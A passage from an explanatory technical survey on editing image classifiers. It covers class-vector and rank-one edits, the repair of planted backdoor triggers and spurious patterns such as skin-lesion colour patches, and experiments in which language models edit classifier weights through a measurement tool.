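The edits are fairly independent on easy datasets. The formula predicts less interference when there are more classes, but shifting the features did more damage on the three larger datasets, probably because they contain more classes that look alike. On ViT-B/32, which cuts pictures into larger patches, changing the weights to forget one aerial scene lowered accuracy on the others from 96.1% to 65.4%. Some of the damage comes from the training procedure. With a different error measure, ViT-B/16 kept 79.3% accuracy on the other textures instead of 72.9%.

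According to *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026), existing methods for making a network forget a class often suppress it at the classification head without removing the evidence for it inside the network. Shifting the final features has the same weakness, because it leaves the earlier layers' computations unchanged.

### Results on snow and misleading labels

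Kim and Do tested appearance changes on the snow photographs and the six iPod-labelled objects from 2021, using three CLIP vision transformers. The table gives the percentage accuracy averaged over classes.

| Method | Snow, B/16 | Snow, B/32 | Snow, L/14 | Text, B/16 | Text, B/32 | Text, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 55.2 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 48.9 | 76.7 | 38.9 |
| Retraining on the target class | 55.8 | 55.8 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 66.7 | 98.8 |
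| Random vector | 26.2 | 16.2 | 49.7 | 41.1 | 74.4 | 33.3 |
| Direct matching | 72.0 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 97.7 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Class vector, features shifted | 69.7 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 88.9 | 98.9 | 93.3 |
| Class vector, weights changed | 72.7 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 93.3 |

Both versions improved on the unedited classifier in every column, but the random vector did not, so the direction of the shift matters. Retraining needed more data and caught up once it used more than about 35% of the available images.

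Kim and Do did not compare class vectors with the rank-one edit. They cite Santurkar and colleagues for their direct-matching baseline, but it trains the network to match individual images to the target class's features, without the rank-one edit's mask, key statistics or limit on rank. On snow, direct matching did nearly as well as the permanent class-vector edit, which led by 0.7, 2.3 and 3.7 points on the three networks. Shifting the features did worse than direct matching on all three.

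Those leads are small given how few photographs were tested. Kim and Do describe seven classes of 20 snowy photographs, with five per class used for the permanent edit and the rest for testing, so each test photograph changes the score by about a point. The original collection had only nine photographs of traffic lights. If their copy did too, using five for the edit would leave four for testing, and each of those would change the average across classes by 3.6 points.

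The remaining photographs were new, but they showed the same classes on the same kind of real snow. Kim and Do made the edits class by class, so success on these photographs amounts to success on new images of the target class. They do not report accuracy after the snow edit on ordinary photographs, on unedited classes, or on real snowploughs, so the gain could come partly from a general bias towards predicting the edited class.

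The text results suggest that this happens. ViT-B/16 recognised 75.0% of the objects when they had no label, but 98.9% of the labelled objects after the permanent edit. An edit that only cancelled the effect of the word should have restored accuracy to about 75%. The additional gain probably comes from pulling all images of an object towards one point that the head classifies correctly.

The text test also contains less new material than its size suggests. Kim and Do made about 90 images from photographs of six objects by adding digital text, rotating, cropping and changing colours. They used four of these images for the permanent edit and tested on the rest, so an editing image and a test image could be altered copies of the same photograph.

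The researchers also used class vectors to attack a classifier without changing its weights. They optimised a patch covering 0.8% of the picture so that its features matched the difference between two class vectors. ViT-B/32 then assigned 99.8% of the pictures with the patch to the class the attacker had chosen.

### Editing by class or by concept

Class vectors need less preparation than a rank-one edit. The method compares averages instead of matching positions, so the snowy and ordinary buses can be different vehicles in different places, and the user needs neither a mask nor a restyled copy. Kim and Do say on their project page that fewer than five reference images per class are often enough. The images still need class labels, and the user must know which ones contain snow.

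The drawback is that a concept shared by many classes may need many edits. After correcting buses on snow, scooters and fire trucks still need their own edits, each with its own photographs, and every edit can disturb similar classes. Kim and Do want edits to stay within a class, which suits forgetting a class or changing its label. A concept edit, by contrast, is supposed to help classes whose images weren't used to make it.

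An average difference in features can also be applied beyond one class. *No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) compares birds of one class on different backgrounds, then removes the resulting direction from the features of every image, without a gate. It uses the same formula that SwordBench applies to corruptions.

The formula changes each image according to how much of the direction it contains, whereas a class vector shifts every gated image equally. On Waterbirds, a vision transformer's accuracy on its worst combination of bird class and background was 62.5%. The edit raised worst-combination accuracy to 84.0% with directions computed from landbirds and to 78.2% with directions computed from waterbirds. The combination that was worst before the edit belongs to one of these two classes, so directions from the other class must have improved accuracy on it.

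That is some evidence of transfer, but only between two classes. The same procedure failed on UTKFace, where the task was to classify faces by gender and the unwanted cue was age. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 74.3% to 51.0% or 47.1%, depending on which class supplied the directions. Removing one selected direction instead raised it to 79.7% or 76.5%. Gupta and colleagues chose that direction using a validation set, so the user still needs labelled images to find out which version is safe.

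## Rerouting spurious patterns and planted triggers

The landscape backgrounds in bird photographs that Gupta and colleagues removed as a direction are clues that a classifier learned in training. A snowy road is a different problem, because the classifier's training data contained few of them. Yang and colleagues argue in their March 2026 paper on model rectification that rank-one edits are better suited to repairing learned faults than to adapting a classifier to new appearances.

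The research covered three kinds of fault. A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that an attacker has linked to one class during training, so the classifier assigns that class to any picture containing the pattern. A spurious pattern appears mostly in pictures of one class, and the classifier uses it as a clue even when its answer is right. In feature leakage, the classifier responds to a part of the picture that carries no information.

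The repair uses the same rank-one update as the snow edit. The key k* comes from the corrupted image x′, and the new value v* comes from a cleaned copy x. Yang and colleagues apply the constraint to the whole image, so they don't need a mask.

### The case for repair

In repair, the network has already been trained on the bad pattern and computes the right features for the clean picture, so the edit only has to connect the pattern to those features. Yang and colleagues argue that in adaptation, the edit has to create an association for a key that the network has never received.

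Repair and the snow edit both take their new values from a picture that the network can handle, which for the snow edit is the police van on bare asphalt. Repair differs in its key, which resembles keys that the layer received during training.

Two lemmas support the argument. The first covers the case where k* has a part r outside the span of the old keys, which is the set of all vectors that weighted sums of them can produce. The second-moment matrix C then contains no information about r, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the update cannot fully separate k* from the old keys and therefore disturbs existing behaviour. The second lemma is that estimating a key accurately under distribution shift requires many pictures, and more of them if the shifted pictures vary a lot.

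### Whether an unfamiliar key damages old behaviour

The claim about the span fails a simple algebraic check. Write k* = k̂ + r, where k̂ lies in the span of the old keys and r is at right angles to all of them. Now change the weights along r alone:

W₁ = W₀ + (v* − W₀k*)rᵀ / |r|²

Since rᵀk* = |r|², the new weights give W₁k* = v*, so the edit stores the new value exactly. For every old key k, rᵀk = 0, so W₁k = W₀k and the output is unchanged.

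The earlier worked example had four old keys at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). Without the key at (0, 1), the edited key (1, 1) has r = (0, 1), and the new matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). This matrix maps (1, 1) to the requested (2, 1) and still returns (1, 0) for every remaining old key, so the total damage falls from 0.8 to zero.

The standard formula gives nearly the same result. C has no inverse in this case, so a program would add a small constant λ to its diagonal. With λ = 0.01, an old key receives only about 0.25% of the correction. This is because, as Yang and colleagues' own proof shows, C⁻¹r equals r/λ and is at right angles to the old keys. The component they blame for the damage therefore cannot change any old output.

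The proposed remedy is to count k* among the training keys, which makes r zero by definition. But if C is already invertible, including k* in it changes only the length of C⁻¹k*. In the original worked example, C⁻¹k* changes from (0.25, 1) to (1/9, 4/9), which lies on the same line, and Λ compensates for the shorter length, so the edit is identical.

Other researchers deliberately look for directions that the old keys do not use. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) project each edit of a language model onto those directions and prove that the outputs for the old keys stay the same. After 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3, 98.9% of the edits to one set of facts were effective, compared with 65.7% for an earlier method without the projection. X-Edit, which Liu and colleagues built for medical images, relies on the same guarantee. It needs only the stored key statistics at editing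 time, so a hospital would not have to keep the anchor images available.

In real networks, keys seldom lie entirely inside or outside the span. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the second-moment matrix of a language model usually has full rank, so no direction is completely unused. AlphaEdit treats rarely used directions as unused, and the small disturbances this causes add up over thousands of edits. Image classifiers probably behave similarly. A late layer of VGG16 has 512 input features and receives 196 keys from each picture, so three pictures supply more keys than the layer has input features.

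The more likely weakness is that one picture gives a poor estimate of r. Part of r may be specific to that photograph, like the van part of the key in the snow edit, so a new snowy road would get only some of the correction. A short r causes another problem because the formula divides by |r|². If r has length 0.1, any new picture whose key extends just 0.05 in the direction of r gets half the correction, whether or not it shows snow. The guarantee for old keys does not rule out either problem, because both affect new pictures.

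### Whether adaptation needs more pictures

The sample-size lemma assumes that the average squared error with m pictures is at most δ/m, where δ measures how much the pictures vary. It concludes that an error below ε² requires at least δ/ε² pictures.

This treats an upper bound as the actual error. If δ is 10 and the permitted error is 0.1, the lemma requires 100 pictures. But the true error could be 1/m, which also satisfies the assumption, and then ten pictures would be enough. So 100 pictures are sufficient but may not be necessary.

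Yang and colleagues add that repair avoids the problem because training on the clean and corrupted pair brings the corrupted features to their target. Their proof assumes that the training error includes the distance between those features and the target, then shows that this distance goes to zero if the error does. This is correct, but the same argument would apply to a snowy and a bare road, and it covers only the pair used for the edit.

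A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. A planted logo has almost the same pixels in every picture, so one example may contain most of the information the edit needs. Snow varies in colour, depth and light, so the examples need to cover more of that variation. On this account, the difference comes from how much the pattern varies, and training on the pattern helps only if the network learned to represent its different forms similarly. Yang and colleagues do not report adaptation edits on the same networks, so their experiments cannot measure the difference directly.

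### Choosing the layer by attribution

Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time and found that the best layer changed with the dataset and the fault. To choose a layer without trying them all, they use integrated gradients, a method for dividing a change in a network's output among its features. A program moves the picture in steps from the corrupted version x′ to the clean version x and records how sensitive the output is to each feature along the way. The attribution of feature i is

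Mᵢ = (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)) × the average gradient of the output with respect to feature i

Suppose a layer has two features, whose values change from (3, 1) to (1, 2) when the pattern disappears. The score of the right class is the second feature minus twice the first, so it rises from −5 to 0. The attributions are (1 − 3) × (−2) = 4 for the first feature and (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 for the second, so the first feature accounts for four-fifths of the rise.

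The program then multiplies each layer's attributions by C⁻¹k*, the direction in which a rank-one edit would act, and selects the layer with the largest result. This favours layers where the pattern matters to the output and the edit direction is large.

Yang and colleagues justify comparing layers by stating that the attributions in every layer add up to the full change in the output. This holds only approximately inside a network. For example, if a feature grows as the square of the distance travelled, from 0 to 1, and the output is the square of that feature, the output rises by 1 but the formula assigns only 2/3. In a ResNet, part of the change also bypasses the layer through the skip connections.

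Yang and colleagues tested the score by editing the layers of 12 faulty networks one at a time to find the best layer in each, then comparing it with the layer the score ranked first. The top-ranked layer was the best one in four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNet-B4s. Choosing layers at random would have found the best one in about one of the 12 networks. The best layer was always among the top five, but that is a weak result for a network with only eight candidate layers.

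This direct test matters because knowing where a network processes something does not always help with editing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the success of edits to language models with the results of causal tracing, the method X-Edit uses to choose layers. Once the choice of layer was known, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. The attribution score has the advantage of including the edit's own direction. As with the learned masks, though, a successful repair would not prove that the chosen layer stores the trigger. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* found that the best possible edits at random places in a language model could work as well as changing the whole model.

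### The repair loop

An edit changes the network, so the best layer for the next edit may be a different one. Yang and colleagues repeat the choice as follows:

1. Measure the gap between the network's outputs for the clean and corrupted pictures.
2. Compute the attribution score for every layer and select the highest.
3. Make a rank-one edit to that layer for a fixed number of training rounds.
4. Measure the gap again, along with the loss of overall accuracy.
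5. Keep the edit if the loss is within a set budget. Otherwise, return the last version that met the budget.
6. Stop when the gap is small enough, or go back to step 2.

The budget was three percentage points for triggers, seven for spurious patterns in ordinary photographs and five for skin lesions, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had allowed 0.25 points. The total change also need not be rank one, because the loop can edit several layers or the same layer more than once.

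Step 4 requires labelled pictures, so a repair "with one cleaned image" uses one pair to make the edit and a larger set to decide when to stop. If that larger set is the test set, the reported accuracy will be slightly too high.

### Results for planted triggers

The main experiments used ResNet-18 networks with a planted half-transparent logo. Trigger success in the table is the percentage of pictures with the logo that the network assigns to the attacker's class. Fine-tuning and the last-layer edit changed only the last convolutional layer, while the full loop could choose any layer. P-ClArC and A-ClArC are earlier repair methods that find a direction for the unwanted pattern in the network's features. P-ClArC suppresses the direction, and A-ClArC adds it to other pictures so that it stops being informative.

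| Method | Cleaned images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 trigger success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83 | 73.07 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58 | 13.22 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 89.97 | 6.21 | 65.42 | 8.09 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.53 | 6.32 | 67.17 | 8.73 |
| Last-layer edit | 1 | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
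| Full loop | 1 | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
| Full loop | 20 | 93.61 | 0.26 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

With one cleaned image, the edits suppressed the trigger far better than fine-tuning did, even when both changed only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the full loop barely reduced accuracy.

On ImageNet the loop lowered accuracy by 2.28 points, about twice the loss from editing only the last layer. It reduced trigger success to 1.61%, compared with 3.01% for the last-layer edit, which may not justify the extra loss of accuracy. The loop had a clearer advantage with a second logo, where it reduced trigger success on ImageNet from 78.24% to 6.15%, while the last-layer edit left it at 15.24% and lowered accuracy more. With 20 cleaned images, the accuracy loss almost disappeared for both logos.

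An average loss of 2.28 points could hide severe damage to a few classes. The model would lose that much if it got every image wrong in about 33 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and did as well as before on the rest, assuming those 33 started at average accuracy. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, found such concentrated losses after other kinds of repair. On CIFAR-100, a method that switches off suspicious neurons lowered overall accuracy by only 1.91 points, but accuracy in the attacker's class fell by 52 points. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, trigger and repair method they examined, however, the attacker's class never had the largest loss, so checking it alone would miss most of the damage.

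Trigger success is also an incomplete measure of repair, because a picture can escape the attacker's class and still get a wrong label. In an extreme example, *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) detects suspicious feature vectors and replaces them with the average for all classes except the attacker's. At the strength Yu chose, every flagged picture receives the same features and therefore the same label, yet trigger success averaged only 7.1% across four triggers. A rank-one edit is meant to restore the features of each clean picture, but Yang and colleagues do not report how often the repaired networks label triggered pictures correctly.

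### Other positions, strengths and kinds of trigger

Yang and colleagues also tested whether an edit made from one version of a trigger works on other versions. In one experiment, they made the edit with the logo in the bottom right corner, and trigger success there fell from 99.74% to 6.36%. With the logo at the top left, in the centre or at the bottom left, it fell from over 99% to between 8.95% and 9.47%. In another experiment, an edit using a single corrupted picture reduced trigger success to between 5.17% and 7.91% at four levels of visibility, from faint to fully opaque.

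The correction spreads beyond the version of the trigger used to make it. But the training data included the trigger in all these positions and at all these visibility levels, and the network learned to give every version the same class. Its later layers probably represent these versions similarly, so a correction to one would also reach the others. Convolutional layers also apply the same filters at every position, which helps the correction carry over when the trigger moves. The experiments therefore measure spread only among versions that appeared in training.

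A test of unseen shift would leave some versions of the trigger out of the network's training, check which of them still activate the fault before the edit, and then measure whether the edit suppresses those too. Without the check before the edit, low trigger success could mean that the network never responded to the new version. Yang and colleagues also trained one network with the trigger in the top right position but give no result for that position. Such a result would not fill this gap, because the position was in the training data.

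They expect the method to carry over to more sophisticated attacks because the attack they used is especially strong, but Yu's results give reason for caution. Yu used matched pairs to estimate the direction that separates triggered from clean features, then removed it from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. This worked mainly against a small patch. Triggers that warped the picture, blended another image into it or added a wave pattern still succeeded 68%, 89% and 94% of the time.

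Removing a direction changes the prediction only if it eliminates the lead of the attacker's class. If that class leads by 8, and the edit lowers its score by 5 and raises the best alternative's by 1, the class still leads by 2. Yang and colleagues repaired a blended logo much more successfully, perhaps because their edit supplies the clean features instead of only deleting the unwanted ones. The two studies used different networks and triggers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

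All these edits require the user to know what the trigger looks like, or at least to have a triggered picture and a cleaned copy. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) handles an unknown trigger in CLIP by first reconstructing it from the model. It then repairs the model by arithmetic on the weights, as with task vectors, using about a hundredth of the data that earlier CLIP defences required.

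### Spurious patterns and skin lesions

For spurious patterns, the aim is to make the network equally accurate on pictures with and without the pattern. The table gives accuracy on the affected class for CIFAR-10, where the researchers added the pattern themselves, and for photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches occur naturally. The edits used one cleaned image for CIFAR-10 and ten for the skin lesions, while the other methods used 20.

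| Method | CIFAR-10, without pattern | CIFAR-10, with pattern | Gap | Skin, without patch | Skin, with patch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 94.4 | 100.0 | 5.6 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.0 | 99.6 | 10.7 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| P-ClArC | 16.9 | 17.1 | 0.2 | – | – | – |
| A-ClArC | 76.8 | 79.3 | 2.6 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| Last-layer edit | 96.7 | 98.9 | 2.2 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
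| Full loop | 94.3 | 96.2 | 1.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

The gap is not enough by itself to judge a method, because P-ClArC nearly closed it on CIFAR-10 by making the network fail on almost the whole class. The edits reduced the gap while keeping accuracy on pictures without the pattern. On ImageNet, one cleaned image reduced the gap from 10.4 points to 4.2, but with 50 test pictures per class, that reduction amounts to about three pictures.

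The repair of feature leakage was less complete. Yang and colleagues used handwritten digits with an empty block above or below them, and measured how much the network responded to the block. Editing with one cleaned image reduced this response by a third, and accuracy fell from 99.17% to 99.03%.

The skin lesion result is the most relevant to practice, because the patches are colour charts that appear beside some lesions, not planted triggers. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found them in 46% of the benign images in the public ISIC collection and in none of the malignant ones. A classifier can therefore learn that a patch means a benign lesion.

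Closing the gap almost completely may be the wrong target. Nauta and colleagues trained a VGG16 that recognised 99.9% of benign lesions with patches. After a program painted skin over the patches, the model still recognised 78.8% of these lesions, but it recognised only 53.7% of the benign lesions that had never had a patch. They suggest that patches may occur more often beside lesions that are easy to recognise. If the same holds for the images that Yang and colleagues used, the patches did not cause all of their 26-point gap, and a perfect repair would have left the rest. A gap of 1.5 points could then mean that the edit also made some easy lesions harder to recognise.

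The dangerous mistake is to call a malignant lesion benign because a patch lies next to it. Nauta and colleagues tested this by inserting patches into malignant images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and it then labelled 69.5% of them benign. Retraining on images with the patches painted over reduced this to 33.5%. Removing the misleading association from the data did not teach the classifier to ignore patches, because the retraining images contained none. A rank-one edit specifies what the network should compute when a patch is present, so it might do better. Yang and colleagues do not report this test, and their results for benign lesions cannot show whether the edit would prevent the mistake on malignant ones.

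A shortage of counter-examples also makes a repair difficult to tune. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods, including P-ClArC, on small and heavily biased datasets. They could not choose settings reliably because the validation data had so few counter-examples. The malignant skin lesion images include no natural counter-examples, so a user would have to make them by inserting patches, as Nauta and colleagues did.

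Yang and colleagues obtained a much smaller benefit on Waterbirds, where the misleading clue is a land or water background. With ten cleaned images, a ResNet-34's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.9% to 69.2%, which removed about a sixth of the errors in that group. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.7%. Stretches of water or forest vary much more than copies of a logo do, which may explain the smaller benefit. The argument for repair would have predicted a better result, because both kinds of background appeared throughout the network's training.

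## Language models that edit a classifier's weights by hand

The methods described so far all use a fixed procedure to compute the weight change. In November 2026, Ropinski and Kranz had language models choose the change instead. The language model measures how an image classifier responds to a few pictures, decides which weights to change and by how much, and checks the effect before submitting the edit. In about half of the main experiments, the request was to move a bird species or another narrow category to a different class, which is the most direct form of relabelling.

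### Earlier work on weight-space programming

The approach was only weeks old. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inspect and change other networks without gradient descent. In the best-known case, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often gets stuck repeating itself. Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

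Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that this edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical ability. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit shifts the network's features along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the existing features. In a single layer, this is a rank-one weight change.

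Language models are worse at working out what a network does from its weights alone. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text. The model found that the output weights of one classifier fell into two groups, which were vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes, the model still found the groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes it tried to interpret. It had apparently relied on its memory of the dataset's usual order.

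Writing an image classifier's weights from scratch is also hard. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra's network for handwritten digits did worse than a simple classifier that compares each picture with templates. Editing an existing classifier is easier in this respect because training has already produced the visual features.

### What the language model can see and change

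Each session has one trained classifier and one request. The request comes with five support images to relabel, or eight to correct, and 64 reference images whose predictions should stay the same.

A program called WeightLab runs the classifier on the images and returns numbers to the language model, which never receives the images themselves. These numbers include the classifier's predictions, the lead of one class over another, and the average activity of each feature in the two groups of images.

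The language model can make up to 20 measurements, 30 reads and 8 edits. A read returns at most 512 weights, while one edit can change up to 65,536, enough to rewrite the whole head of any classifier in the study. The language model can change weights anywhere in the network, but it has no gradients and cannot add layers. It has no information about how the researchers trained the classifier.

The editors relied much more on measurements than on reading weights. Across the study, Opus made about 13 measurements per session but read weights only about once every two sessions. The weaknesses Ahmed found therefore matter less here.

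### The requests and the net score

There were three kinds of request:

- **Relabelling** moves one bird species on Waterbirds, or one of the 100 fine classes on CIFAR-100, which the classifier sorts into 20 broader ones.
- **Fixing a confusion** corrects images of one class that the classifier mistakes for a particular other class. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-100 and on Entity-30, which has 30 broad classes made from ImageNet.
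- **Fixing a subgroup** corrects misclassified sketches of one class in PACS, a dataset that also contains photographs, paintings and cartoons.

The researchers scored each edit on test images that the language model had received no information about:

net score = success − side effect

For relabelling, success is the share of the category's test images that the classifier now assigns to the destination class. The side effect is the share of all other test images whose prediction changes. For the two kinds of correction, success is the share of targeted errors that the edit fixes, and the side effect is the share of previously correct predictions on images outside the target group that become wrong.

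An edit with a success of 0.73 and a side effect of 0.11 scores 0.62. This score can look good even when the side effect changes many predictions, because the two shares refer to groups of very different sizes. If the 200 species in Waterbirds are equally common in the test set, a side effect of 0.11 changes about as many predictions as there are images of 22 species.

The relabelling score on Waterbirds is also above zero before any edit. The dataset has only two classes, so any image of the species that the classifier gets wrong is already assigned to the destination class. An unedited classifier with 87.5% accuracy would therefore score about 0.12 on a typical species.

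### Results on ordinary classifiers

On classifiers with standard training, the average net score was 0.63 for Astra and 0.60 for Opus. The table gives both editors' scores, with more detail for Opus. The last column is the change in accuracy on the full test set, in percentage points.

| Request | Classifier | Astra, net score | Opus, net score | Opus, success | Opus, side effect | Opus, accuracy change |
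|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.101 | −5.1 |
| Relabelling, Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.059 | −3.8 |
| Relabelling, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.035 | −2.8 |
| Relabelling, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.029 | −3.0 |
| Confusion, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.014 | −0.8 |
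| Confusion, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.004 | −0.2 |
| Confusion, Entity-30 | ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.014 | −1.0 |
| Sketches, PACS | ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.057 | −3.4 |
| Sketches, PACS | ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.070 | −4.1 |

The edits carried over to new images. When Opus edited the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, five support images were enough to move 84% of a fine class's unseen images.

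Waterbirds was much harder. A classifier that only has to separate landbirds from waterbirds does not need to represent each species distinctly, so features typical of one species may also be active for many others. Side effects are also more likely with only two classes, because any loss of evidence for one favours the other.

After the final edit, accuracy averaged over the settings was still 3 to 4 points below its original level for every training method. Santurkar and colleagues allowed a loss of only 0.25 points in their synthetic test. A small part of the 3 to 4 point loss is intended, because the accuracy measure counts successfully relabelled images as errors. If all fine classes in CIFAR-100 are equally common, moving a whole class lowers accuracy by at most one point.

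That doesn't explain the drop in accuracy on the correction tasks, where a successful edit should raise it. Accuracy fell in all five settings, so Opus's edits caused more errors than they removed. *WeightBench* (2026), another benchmark of language models as weight editors, similarly concludes that the models still lack the precision to repair networks without damaging other behaviour.

### What the editors changed

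Nearly all the edits were to the classifier's head. Astra changed the head's weights in 291 of 292 sessions in the main experiments, and Opus did so in 296 of 308. Opus also edited earlier layers in 14 sessions, mostly on the ResNet-18 for Waterbirds.

Opus's edits to the head were almost exactly rank one. They raised the destination class's score and lowered the source class's score, using the features that differed most between the support and reference images. Opus typically changed the weights of only 2% to 8% of the features. Astra changed the weights of many more, averaging 206 of the 512 features on ResNet-18 and 638 of the 768 on ViT-B/16.

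The interface may have encouraged this approach. One WeightLab tool ranks features by how much their average activity differs between the two groups of images, and another lists how much each feature contributes to one class's lead over another. Together they provide most of the information needed to edit the head. A tool that compared features position by position might have led to more edits in earlier layers.

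Both editors achieved most of their final net score with the first edit. Opus's first edit also lowered accuracy by about 10 points, but later edits recovered much of that loss. In a separate test on Waterbirds, allowing 12 edits instead of 8 made no detectable difference.

### Edit-Ready Training

Since the editors nearly always change the head, a classifier might be easier to edit if its features suited such changes. Ropinski and Kranz's method, Edit-Ready Training, practises simulated edits while the classifier is still learning. Each training step includes a few practice edits, which move a concept s from class y to class t as follows:

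1. Compute the average final features of four support images of s, μ_S, and of reference images of other concepts, μ_R.
2. Derive a direction d from the difference μ_S − μ_R. In one version, d is 1 for the eight features with the largest differences and 0 for the rest. In the other, d is the whole difference, scaled to length one.
3. Make a temporary head, W′ = W₀ + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ. The vectors e_t and e_y select the rows for the two classes, so the edit adds βd to the row for t and subtracts it from the row for y.
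4. Test the temporary head on four other images of s, which should now get class t, and on the reference images, whose predictions should not change.
5. Adjust the weights of the whole network to reduce both kinds of error as well as the ordinary training error, then discard the temporary head.

In the eight-feature version, W₀ is the current head. The other version first removes every class's existing response to d, using the same operation SwordBench uses to remove a corruption.

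The step size β is the smallest that makes t lead y by a chosen margin δ, averaged over the support images:

β = (m_S + δ) / (2μ_Sᵀd)

Here m_S is the average lead of y over t before the step, and μ_Sᵀd measures how strongly the support images' features align with the direction d. The 2 appears because the edit raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount. The method keeps β between 0 and 10 and treats any alignment below 0.1 as 0.1.

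Suppose y leads t by 3, the required margin is 1 and the alignment is 2. Then β = (3 + 1)/(2 × 2) = 1. The edit raises the score for t by 2 and lowers the score for y by 2, so t now leads by 1.

An unrelated image with an alignment of 0.5 also shifts towards t, by 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. If y led by only 0.6 on that image, the prediction wrongly changes. Training can prevent this by making the two images' features less similar, which is why the errors must reach the earlier layers as well as the head.

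Edit-Ready Training adapts an idea from *Editable Neural Networks* (2020), in which Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues trained networks so that a few steps of gradient descent could correct an error without causing others. Edit-Ready Training replaces those steps with the kind of edit that Opus had made in early trials.

### Where the training helps

Edit-Ready Training raised the average net score to 0.74 for Astra and 0.72 for Opus. The table shows the gains over classifiers with standard training on the same requests.

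| Request | Classifier | Astra, net score | Astra, gain | Opus, net score | Opus, gain | Opus, accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 0.63 | +0.23 | 0.63 | +0.16 | −6.3 |
| Relabelling, Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 0.74 | +0.24 | 0.76 | +0.44 | −6.5 |
| Relabelling, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.71 | +0.07 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −4.0 |
| Relabelling, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | +0.05 | 0.86 | +0.05 | −2.4 |
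| Confusion, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.65 | +0.04 | 0.61 | +0.02 | −1.5 |
| Confusion, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 0.75 | +0.08 | 0.74 | +0.12 | −0.2 |
| Confusion, Entity-30 | ResNet-50 | 0.79 | +0.33 | 0.74 | +0.30 | −2.4 |
| Sketches, PACS | ResNet-18 | 0.81 | +0.03 | 0.70 | −0.02 | −5.4 |
| Sketches, PACS | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | −0.02 | 0.80 | −0.01 | −6.6 |

The large gains are on Waterbirds and Entity-30, where standard classifiers were hard to edit. There was little gain on PACS or in relabelling on CIFAR-100. With about eight sessions per setting, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. Edit-Ready Training also wasn't clearly better than the 2020 approach, which averaged 0.71 for Astra and 0.68 for Opus.

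Some of the benefit on Waterbirds may come from starting with a better classifier. Before any edit, Edit-Ready Training gave 91.4% accuracy with ResNet-18 and 93.2% with ViT-B/16, compared with 87.5% for both standard classifiers. The practice edits use species labels, which standard two-class training ignores. On Entity-30, accuracy before editing was slightly lower than with standard training, so a better starting classifier can't explain the gain there.

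Most of the benefit extended to species left out of the practice edits. Including the tested species in those edits raised Opus's net score by a further 0.08 and made almost no difference for Astra. However, ordinary training still included the left-out species under their original classes, so the classifier had been trained on them.

The net score can also obscure losses in accuracy. Averaged over the nine settings, Opus's edits lowered accuracy by 2.7 points after standard training and by 3.9 points after Edit-Ready Training. On PACS with ViT-B/16, the net scores were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80, but accuracy after the edit was 85.9% with standard training and 78.4% with Edit-Ready Training. The Edit-Ready classifier was less accurate to begin with and lost more accuracy when edited.

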